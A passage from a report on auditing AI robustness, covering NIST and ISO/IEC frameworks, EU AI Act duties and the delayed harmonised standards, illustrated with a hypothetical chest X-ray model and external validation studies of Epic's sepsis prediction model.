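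Surve and colleagues also applied the questions to an accident in October 2023, when a robotaxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco while pulling over after a collision. They could answer only 51 of the 159 questions from public documents, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. Documents about an accident rarely mention what went well, so this result is to be expected and doesn't show that an audit would have prevented the accident. But the 108 unanswered questions show how little an outsider can judge about a company's management system, even after several official investigations.

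### The Measure function in NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives more detail on testing than the ISO/IEC clauses do. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Dhiman wrote in mid-2026 that version 1.0, from January 2023, was still current and that a revision was under way. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

NIST's crosswalk gives the wording of each item in the framework. Several items in Measure bear directly on the new scanner:

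- Measure 1.1: the organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. The developer would have to write down that it has no images from other scanner types.
- Measure 2.3: it demonstrates performance in conditions similar to those where the system will work. A test on old scanners alone wouldn't do this for a hospital that has a new one.
- Measure 2.5: it shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development.
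- Measure 2.6: it shows that the residual risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely, especially beyond the limits of its knowledge. Software that refuses images from an untested scanner would be one way to fail safely.
- Measure 2.13: it evaluates whether its tests and metrics are effective. A developer that did this might notice that one sensitivity figure for the whole hospital hides the worst scanner.

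The crosswalk matches Measure 2.3 with ISO/IEC 42001's material on data quality and on operation and monitoring, but not with its material on verification and validation. A match means only that two items deal with related subjects, and NIST worked from the standard's final draft. Still, a company that used the crosswalk as a checklist could conclude that it can wait until after release to consider realistic conditions.

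The framework has no certificate, so a company that claims to follow it is usually vouching for itself. It also does not specify metrics. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) picks out the most valuable advice on Measure 2.5 from NIST's accompanying playbook. This includes the instruction to establish or identify robustness measures and document them, which again leaves the choice of measure to the company.

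NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 work better together. The developer could copy the framework's Measure 2.3 into the test procedure it keeps under ISO/IEC 42001 control A.6.2.4, so that its own rules require a test on every type of scanner its customers use. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could then record a nonconformity if the developer skipped a scanner type.

### A poor record and a good one

Auditors mostly see records, so an audit depends heavily on what those records contain. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for them. The form is designed for models that process streams of factory measurements, and the paper tries it on a model that predicts the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank. Most of the form's fields also suit an X-ray model.

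The card begins with the model's version, data and intended use. It then defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model should perform well. After that it lists test scenarios, preferably taken from real machines or sites and simulated only where real cases are scarce. The tester reports several performance measures for each scenario, ideally against limits set in advance, and how reliable the model's uncertainty estimates are. The card ends with known limitations.

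Windmann and colleagues recommend increasing the severity of simulated changes in steps and plotting performance at each step. The X-ray model's developer could darken its old images by 10%, 20% and 30% and find the point at which sensitivity drops below 92%. A hospital could then check whether its new scanner's images are darker than that before using the model on any patient.

Here are two records of the same model, both written after the developer tested it on the new scanner. The poor record leaves out that test.

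| Entry | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "X-ray triage AI" | Version number and an identifier for the exact file |
| Domain | "Chest X-rays" | Adults, on three named types of scanner |
| Limit | "High accuracy" | At least 92% sensitivity on each type of scanner, with the date when the developer set it |
| Test data | "Representative sample" | 100 diseased scans from the old scanners and 100 from the new one, none from patients in the training data |
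| Result | "95%, passed" | Old scanners 95% (interval 89% to 98%); new scanner 80% (interval 71% to 87%) |
| Known gaps | Blank | No children; nobody has checked the labels against biopsies |
| Decision | "Approved" | Not for use on the new scanner; more cases needed from the old ones; name and date |
| Next test | "As required" | Before use on any new type of scanner, after any update, or after four misses in 25 cases |

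Every entry in the poor record may be true, but somebody who reads it a year later can't tell which scanners the test covered, or even that scanner coverage was an issue. A certification auditor would probably object to "high accuracy" as a limit, because nobody can check it. The developer could satisfy that objection by writing "at least 90% on the test set" without adding anything about scanners.

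The good record documents a failed test, but an auditor should count the record in the developer's favour because it shows that the developer looked for a weakness, found one and acted on it. A hospital that saw only passes in a developer's records would have reason to ask how hard the tests were.

Other records need to fill the card's gaps. It covers only the model, so a network fault or a radiologist who skims the unflagged scans wouldn't appear on it. It also emphasises realistic disturbances over deliberate attacks, so the security team has to document its own tests. Windmann and colleagues don't consider the card sufficient by itself for a high-risk system under the AI Act.

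In their trial, most of the work was organising the data and scenarios at the start. Software could then produce the card fairly easily. For the X-ray model, a new scanner would then mean adding one more scenario to the card, and the main task would be collecting and labelling enough scans to test it.

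## What the EU AI Act requires and how far its standards have come

Under ISO/IEC 42001, developers largely decide what to record about a model's robustness. The EU AI Act gives them less choice. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them before release, tell buyers what performance to expect and keep the evidence for ten years. But the Act sets no figure for its central requirement, an "appropriate level" of robustness, and work on a separate European standard for robustness began only in August 2026.

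### When the rules reach the X-ray model

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

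The X-ray model is high-risk because of Annex I. EU medical device law puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the job.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to its preamble, the rules were delayed because standards were late and some member states were slow to set up their authorities. The rules will apply on the new dates even if the standards are late again.

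The amendment also means that machinery no longer has to meet the Act's requirements directly, because the Commission will write equivalent ones into the machinery law. Medical devices still have to meet them directly, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate revision of the medical device law, to treat devices in much the same way as machinery. Unless Parliament and the Council adopt that change, the X-ray model's developer has to plan for both laws.

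The two laws may overlap less by then. The amended Act lets the Commission limit a requirement where a product law already protects people at least as well, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. For medical devices, the risk management requirement looks like a good candidate, since the device law already has detailed rules on risk management. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of paperwork.

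If the developer sells the first copy of its system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change. This exemption could discourage repairs, because retraining the model on images from the new scanner might count as a significant change, and the developer would then have to meet all the rules at once. Leaving the weakness alone would be cheaper, although the device law would still require the developer to deal with an unacceptable risk. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant change.

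### Duties before release

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The X-ray model's test data includes no children, so its developer would have to either obtain data from children or rule out using the model on them in the instructions.

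Before release, the provider tests the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and suit the system's purpose. A minimum of 92% sensitivity on each type of scanner would qualify, as would a minimum of 75% if the provider could persuade an assessor that it suited the purpose.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, so software that rejects images from an untested scanner could count towards robustness even if it doesn't improve the model itself. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in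 which a model's own biased outputs become its training data.

Article 15's cybersecurity requirements name particular attacks, including tampering with training data and feeding the model altered inputs. Under the amended Act, products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law, also count as meeting these requirements. That law doesn't cover medical devices, so the X-ray model's developer cannot use this provision.

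Article 13 covers what the provider must tell deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. The developer would therefore have to mention scanners once it knew, or should have foreseen, that a new type could have this effect. The article requires metrics only for accuracy, so a provider might try to describe robustness in words.

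Article 11 and Annex IV cover the technical documentation, which authorities and notified bodies can read but the public cannot. It must include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system. A developer that reported only accuracy for the X-ray model would struggle to do this, because a program that calls every scan healthy is 98% accurate.

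Annex IV also requires accuracy figures for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Most readers will probably take this to mean groups such as women or older patients. Patients on a particular scanner are not an obvious group, so the scanner problem could still go unnoticed in these figures.

Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for this documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The form should save time, but their models still have to meet the same requirements.

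### Measured values and "appropriate" levels

The Act requires numbers in several places, but the provider chooses them or measures them itself.

| Provision | What the provider has to supply | Is there a required number? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, testing | Metrics and thresholds set before the test | Yes, but the provider chooses it |
| Article 9, residual risk | A judgement that the risk is "acceptable" | No |
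| Article 13 | Expected levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes for accuracy; unclear for the others |
| Article 15, general duty | An "appropriate level" of all three | No |
| Article 15, declaration | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | Yes, as measured |
| Article 15, robustness | A system "as resilient as possible" | No |
| Annex IV | Test reports, metrics and accuracy by group | Yes, as measured |
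| Article 72 | Data on performance in use | Yes, as measured, with no target |

The Act has fairly strict disclosure requirements but is vague about how well a system has to perform. The developer could declare a sensitivity of 80% on the new scanner, document it perfectly and meet every row that requires a measured value. To object, an authority would have to argue that 80% was not appropriate or that the remaining risk was not acceptable.

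The disclosures still help that authority. If a developer declared 95%, a measured 80% is evidence that the declaration doesn't hold under the conditions of use. A hospital can also compare two suppliers' figures if both used the same metric. The Act doesn't require a confidence interval, so the hospital would have to ask how many cases each supplier tested.

A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

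### Duties after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The provider writes a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the plan. Under the amendment, it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. According to the preamble, this lets each provider fit its monitoring to its own organisation. The change will also make plans harder to compare, and a provider whose plan is vague won't be violating a mandatory template.

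Some of the data has to come from hospitals. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital arguably controls the input data because it chooses the scanner. If so, the Act would make the hospital partly responsible for connecting an untested machine, which the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could not do.

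If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. This duty depends on someone noticing the risk, and a hospital that sees only one sensitivity figure for all its scanners may have no reason to suspect that the system performs poorly on one of them.

If a hospital group substantially modifies the X-ray model and becomes its new provider, the amended Act also requires the original developer to give the group enough technical documentation to assess compliance, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The developer's written list of failure modes is therefore legally useful to the new provider too. The duty doesn't apply if the developer clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, and it covers only known failures.

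### Who checks a system

Under Article 43, providers assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and hiring. The provider checks its quality management and documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies. A notified body must assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications.

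For the X-ray model, the notified body that assesses it as a medical device also checks the Act's requirements, so the developer doesn't need a separate procedure. Where needed, the notified body can access the training and test data and ask for more tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable duty to test a model.

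This check could have caught the scanner problem, but only if the assessor asked about scanners. A notified body that accepted the 100 old scans as a fair sample would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the developer.

There may also be too few qualified assessors. The amendment lets existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products start assessing AI if an authority has confirmed certain aspects of their competence. But they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start to apply to medical devices.

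### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A provider has to show that its level of robustness is appropriate, and a harmonised standard would make this easier. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. It first did so for AI in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies collect comments on it in a stage called the enquiry, and later vote on the final text.
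3. The Commission checks whether the standard satisfies the request and the law.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the fourth step. Under the Act, compliance is then only "presumed", and an authority with evidence that a system is dangerous can still act against it. The European Commission therefore slightly overstated the effect when it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that manufacturers relying on cited standards are automatically deemed compliant.

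The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers, a limit that the European Commission's 2025 request makes explicit for Articles 9 to 15. Annex ZA of each draft shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act. A buyer who sees a harmonised standard in a sales brochure should check that annex first, because a standard on quality management, for example, gives no presumption about robustness.

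Providers may use other methods but have to describe them in the technical documentation. For robustness, this is currently the only option. The X-ray model's developer could follow the ISO/IEC 24029 test methods and explain why they are enough, but an assessor might disagree.

### The stage each standard has reached

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the furthest along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A provider that follows it can now rely on the presumption of conformity for the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

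The risk management standard, prEN 18228, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, about 15 months late. iTeh Standards lists February 2025 as the due date for that stage and forecasts publication on 30 March 2027.

The plans for a robustness standard have been more confusing. JTC 21 first planned a two-part "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. It then split the work into more parts. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part for robustness. On 4 August, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the German standards institute DIN, listed robustness as Part 5, a separate project.

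DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary describes a standard on transparency. Someone who orders the draft, dated January 2027, to learn how to test an X-ray model may well get advice on writing user instructions instead.

| Subject | Standard | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
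| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft dated January 2027 |
| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | Project began in August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | Under development |

The draft cybersecurity standard is relevant to altered images because the Act treats them as attacks. The draft's Slovenian edition is dated July 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

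EN 18286 took a year to go from a draft for comment in October 2025 to citation in October 2026, which is a rough guide to how long the rest may take. If prEN 18228 takes as long, the Commission will cite it around May 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk rules apply. The robustness standard is less likely to be on time. If producing a draft for comment takes a year and the remaining steps take another, the Commission will cite it in August 2028, the month when the rules start to apply to the X-ray model and eight months after they start to apply to credit scoring. The work already done for the old Part 2 could shorten this, but a failed vote or a critical review by the Commission would lengthen it.

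The gap in standards can also affect whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessment. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid one if it follows harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications cover all the Act's requirements for the system, including robustness.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards. Systems that meet these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that meet harmonised standards. To write them, the Commission would have to settle the technical questions that JTC 21 has found difficult, probably in less time.

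### Why Europe didn't rely on the international standards

CEN and CENELEC had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard. In principle, they could have offered it for citation too, because European law allows a harmonised standard to be a new text, an adapted international standard or an unchanged one.

The main obstacle was how standards define risk. Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, mostly at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explained in 2024 that standards for the Act have to address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while existing international standards focus on risks to an organisation's objectives. A standard that lets a hospital weigh the patients its system misses against a shorter queue could not support a presumption that the system is safe enough for those patients.

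ISO/IEC 23894 is also only guidance, so an assessor would have trouble deciding whether a company had met it. prEN 18228 sets requirements, including that the provider keep a risk management file, which an assessor can inspect.

The new standard draws heavily on medical device standards. Its definition of the risk management file comes from ISO 14971, the device industry's risk standard, and its definitions of risk management and severity come from an ISO/IEC guide for writers of medical device standards. The X-ray model's developer should therefore find it familiar, while a bank with a credit scoring model has more to learn, especially about fundamental rights, which have their own annex. The draft also has a short annex on ISO 31000, presumably to help companies that already use it.

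ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity for similar reasons. The Commission hasn't cited it under the Act, and a certified company manages AI according to objectives it has set itself. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, by contrast, quality means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on reporting serious incidents and on monitoring after release, both of which the Act requires. It also separates risks to the functioning of the management system, such as late staff training, from other risks, such as an AI system missing a tumour.

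A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have to start again, because an annex to the draft matches the draft's clauses with those of that standard. A medical device company can add the new requirements to its existing quality system. Being certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will probably save time on document control and internal audits, but much less on proving that a particular system complies.

### What counts as the state of the art

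The Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft standard prEN 18228 defines this as the stage of technical capability supported by consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note adds that it embodies what people currently and generally accept as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental or technically immature.

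This is sensible for some robustness methods. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences against adversarial inputs soon after they were published, so a law that required the newest defence might make companies install one that fails a year later. The definition also protects small developers, who can't keep up with all the new research. Under it, the X-ray model's developer wouldn't have to offer a certified radius for each scan, but would struggle to justify testing on only one type of scanner when hospitals use several.

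Accepted practice may be poor or out of date. In the review of 516 medical imaging studies cited earlier, only about 6% had tested their models on outside data. If "generally accepted" meant what most people do, a developer could skip such tests. The words "good practice" suggest a stricter reading, in which specialists decide what people ought to do. But without a finished robustness standard, it's unclear which specialists an assessor should ask.

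AI also changes faster than standards do. If prEN 18229-5 is cited in 2028, it will reflect methods experts agreed on in 2026 or 2027. This may not matter much for X-ray models, because comparing results between scanners is simple and won't go out of date. For agents that book appointments or write reports, a two-year-old list of tests could miss the most serious failures. But the definition refers to capability "at a given time", so an assessor could expect more from a new product than from an old one, even under the same standard.

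### Criticism of the robustness duty

Legal scholars and engineers have criticised Article 15 for leaving too much unexplained. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15's wording with machine-learning research. It matches the Act's robustness duty with what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, such as performance under distribution shift, and the cybersecurity duty with adversarial robustness.

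They also point out that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. A system with a fragile model may still be robust if it reliably blocks input from scanners it hasn't been tested with, and a robust model may not make the system robust if the network it depends on is failing. Test methods for models, like those in the ISO/IEC 24029 series, therefore cover only part of what a provider has to show.

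The Act also doesn't specify whether performing "consistently" means giving the same results over time, between groups or in repeated runs. The X-ray model's developer could call it consistent because it performed exactly as before on the old scanners, but a hospital that compared patients on different scanners would disagree.

The Act also requires both an "appropriate" level of robustness and a system that is "as resilient as possible", and these requirements are in tension. A provider could stop at "appropriate" once the system is good enough, but "as resilient as possible", read literally, sets no stopping point, because the developer could always collect more scans. A court would probably read the second phrase in light of the first, taking account of cost and purpose, though no court has yet had to decide.

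*Lost in Vagueness*, the source of the questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", attributes the problem to the Act's attempt to cover every sector with the same wording. The Commission told the standards bodies to give providers at least a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose. According to the paper, the planned standards don't yet contain that much detail.

It proposes several layers. General standards would set the vocabulary and principles. Standards for each field would identify typical risks and suitable tests. An online collection would let providers suggest new methods and share what they had learned. For chest X-rays, the general standard might require a developer to list the conditions that could change. The radiology standard would name scanner type as one of them and suggest how to test it. The collection could include an account of how one model's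 sensitivity fell from 95% to 80%.

The radiology layer would have helped the developer most, because it would have supplied the one condition the developer hadn't thought of. The collection is the weakest part of the proposal. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, and somebody would have to check the methods they submit, because a vendor could otherwise suggest tests that its own product passes.

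Defenders of the Act's open wording reply that one figure cannot fit every use, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' work on accuracy supports them. That is a good reason for a law covering everything from exam marking to surgery to use the word "appropriate", but a weak one for a technical standard to be no more specific than the law. Neither *Lost in Vagueness* nor Nolte and colleagues' analysis depends on a single figure. A standard could require every provider to test each major condition separately, report the worst result and state the number of cases, while leaving each field to set its own pass mark.

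The European Parliament and Council have taken a step towards standards for each field by requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the Act and a product law. A standard for medical devices could contain tests for medical images. But it is supposed to build on the Act's general standards, so it may have to wait for the robustness standard.

The Act's one other possible remedy is in Article 15, which tells the Commission to work with specialist measurement bodies to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A shared set of chest X-rays from many scanners would let hospitals compare products directly. The set would need regular renewal, because developers could otherwise train their models on it.

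### The Ombudsman's inquiry into how the standards are written

The standards will define much of what "appropriate" means, so it matters who writes them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

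The group relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued that if a standard has legal effects, the public should be able to see how it was developed.

In its reply, the Commission accepted that it has to monitor the process and check the results. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it described standard-setting as a private activity based on consensus and said it isn't allowed to interfere with the technical content. It had told the group that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. That makes it hard for the Commission to judge whether one industry has too much influence, though it receives reports every six months on how the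 standards bodies have involved small companies and civil society.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't satisfied with written answers, so in a letter of 30 April 2026 she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026).

The European Ombudsman closed her case on the development of EU standards for AI on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission for improvements, and announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her requests are not binding, so the Commission can decline them.

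Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a company has weakened a draft on robustness, though none of this shows that one has. If the experts drafting prEN 18229-5 decide that a provider needn't report results for each type of scanner, a patients' group may learn of the decision only from the finished draft, without knowing who argued for it. Work on that standard is at an early enough stage that greater openness could still affect it.

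## Checking written claims against measured performance

Until experts finish the European robustness standard, buyers and assessors have to judge for themselves whether a developer's figures are true of the system they are evaluating. Outside researchers have tested enough medical models to show how such figures can be wrong. A model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, has one of the longest records of outside testing.

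### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

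*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

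In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as an input too, so it could get credit for "predicting" what a doctor had already noticed. Singh didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought the question it had answered was of little use to hospitals.

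Michigan's result wasn't unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined the external studies of this model and got an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, and the two lowest results came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the patients a hospital would most like help with.

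In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's claim held up. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

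Better ranking didn't make the alerts reliable. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The older results remain relevant because Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### What the number counts

A reader can't check a claim without knowing what the developer counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the second Epic model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual analysis counts each stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it and the highest score from the whole stay for those who didn't. This analysis gave an AUROC of 0.86.

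The second analysis used hourly predictions from each stay to test whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the first analysis. Many hospitals mute alerts for eight hours after each one, so an early false alert could suppress a later true one. In a simulation of this muting, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

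Both analyses are correct. The first shows whether the model ever flags the right patients, which is useful for drawing up a watchlist. The second is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. The drop may be smaller at other hospitals, since this hospital group used the untuned version. In the four health systems that had tuned the model, the AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85.

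A true claim about an X-ray model can also mislead if it counts patients instead of scans. If a model catches 80% of scans that show disease, and each patient with the disease has three such scans, its developer could claim that it catches 99% of patients by counting a patient as caught when any scan is flagged. This assumes the misses are independent. A hospital that takes one scan per patient would catch 80%.

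A claim should also name the version and be recorded where others can read it. Epic makes details of the second model's development available to its customers, but for the model's AUROC, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic.

### Which patients the data include

The next check is who was in the test and how the testers decided who was ill. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, in which staff did not see the model's scores. The test used three accepted definitions of sepsis, and a company could truthfully advertise the result from any of them. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition that US health authorities use for surveillance, 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.94 with one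 based on the rules for hospital quality reporting.

The mix of patients mattered even more. In about two-thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and few of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, and each such pair raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under the research definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use the model on its wards.

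Testers of chest X-ray models have to decide whether to count disease that an X-ray can't show. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* checked two commercial tools against CT scans of the same patients. Only 55.4% of the abnormalities on CT were visible on the X-ray. A tool that caught 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have a sensitivity of 80% if testers counted only the visible ones, but 44% if they counted all of them. Counting only visible abnormalities is a fairer test of the software, but patients and doctors should know that a clear result leaves a lot of disease undetected.

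### The conditions of the test

A reported performance figure may depend on preparation that a buyer won't do. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study tuned the model before using it, so the results don't show how it would perform without tuning.

They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour when the patient had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis. The model detected 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases if the excluded ones count as misses. The exclusion is defensible, because a model can hardly give early warning of sepsis already present on arrival. But a manager who reads "60% sensitivity" will probably assume it applies to all sepsis patients.

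Alert thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR with its threshold left at the factory setting. The software carries the CE mark that medical devices need in the EU. The researchers ran it on X-rays of 940 patients from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, taken on machines from four manufacturers. They counted only abnormalities that CT had confirmed and that were visible on the X-ray.

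| Finding | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 91% | 76% to 97% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 90% | 71% to 97% |
| Fluid around the lung | 84% | 79% to 89% |
| Nodule or mass | 77% | 67% to 84% |
| Partly deflated lung tissue (atelectasis) | 64% | 56% to 72% |

"Up to 91% sensitivity" would be accurate for this product but a poor guide for a hospital that wants to find tumours. The patients had all needed a CT scan as well, so they were probably sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. That makes the share of correct alerts higher than it would be in a screening clinic.

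### Who ran the test, and how many cases they had

The word "independent" in a study's title doesn't establish that the study was independent. Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025) call *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* an independent clinical study, but several of them have addresses at NeuralMed, a Brazilian company. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a buyer should find out whether the company made or sells the system, and who chose the scans.

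Many reports of AI evaluations leave out information that readers need to judge the results. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 such reports. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, which readers need to spot a conflict of interest. Six mentioned some form of review, and few explained what would make the results obsolete.

Some figures also rest on very few cases. The 90% for collapsed lungs in the table, for example, is based on 21. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes three studies of AEYE-DS, a system that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. In the first, the researchers set a goal of 82% sensitivity in advance. The system reached 93%, with an interval from 83% to 97%, so even the lower end met the goal. In the two later studies, which used a handheld camera, it reached 92% and 93%, but the intervals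 started at 79% and 80%, so neither study alone would show that sensitivity is at least 82%.

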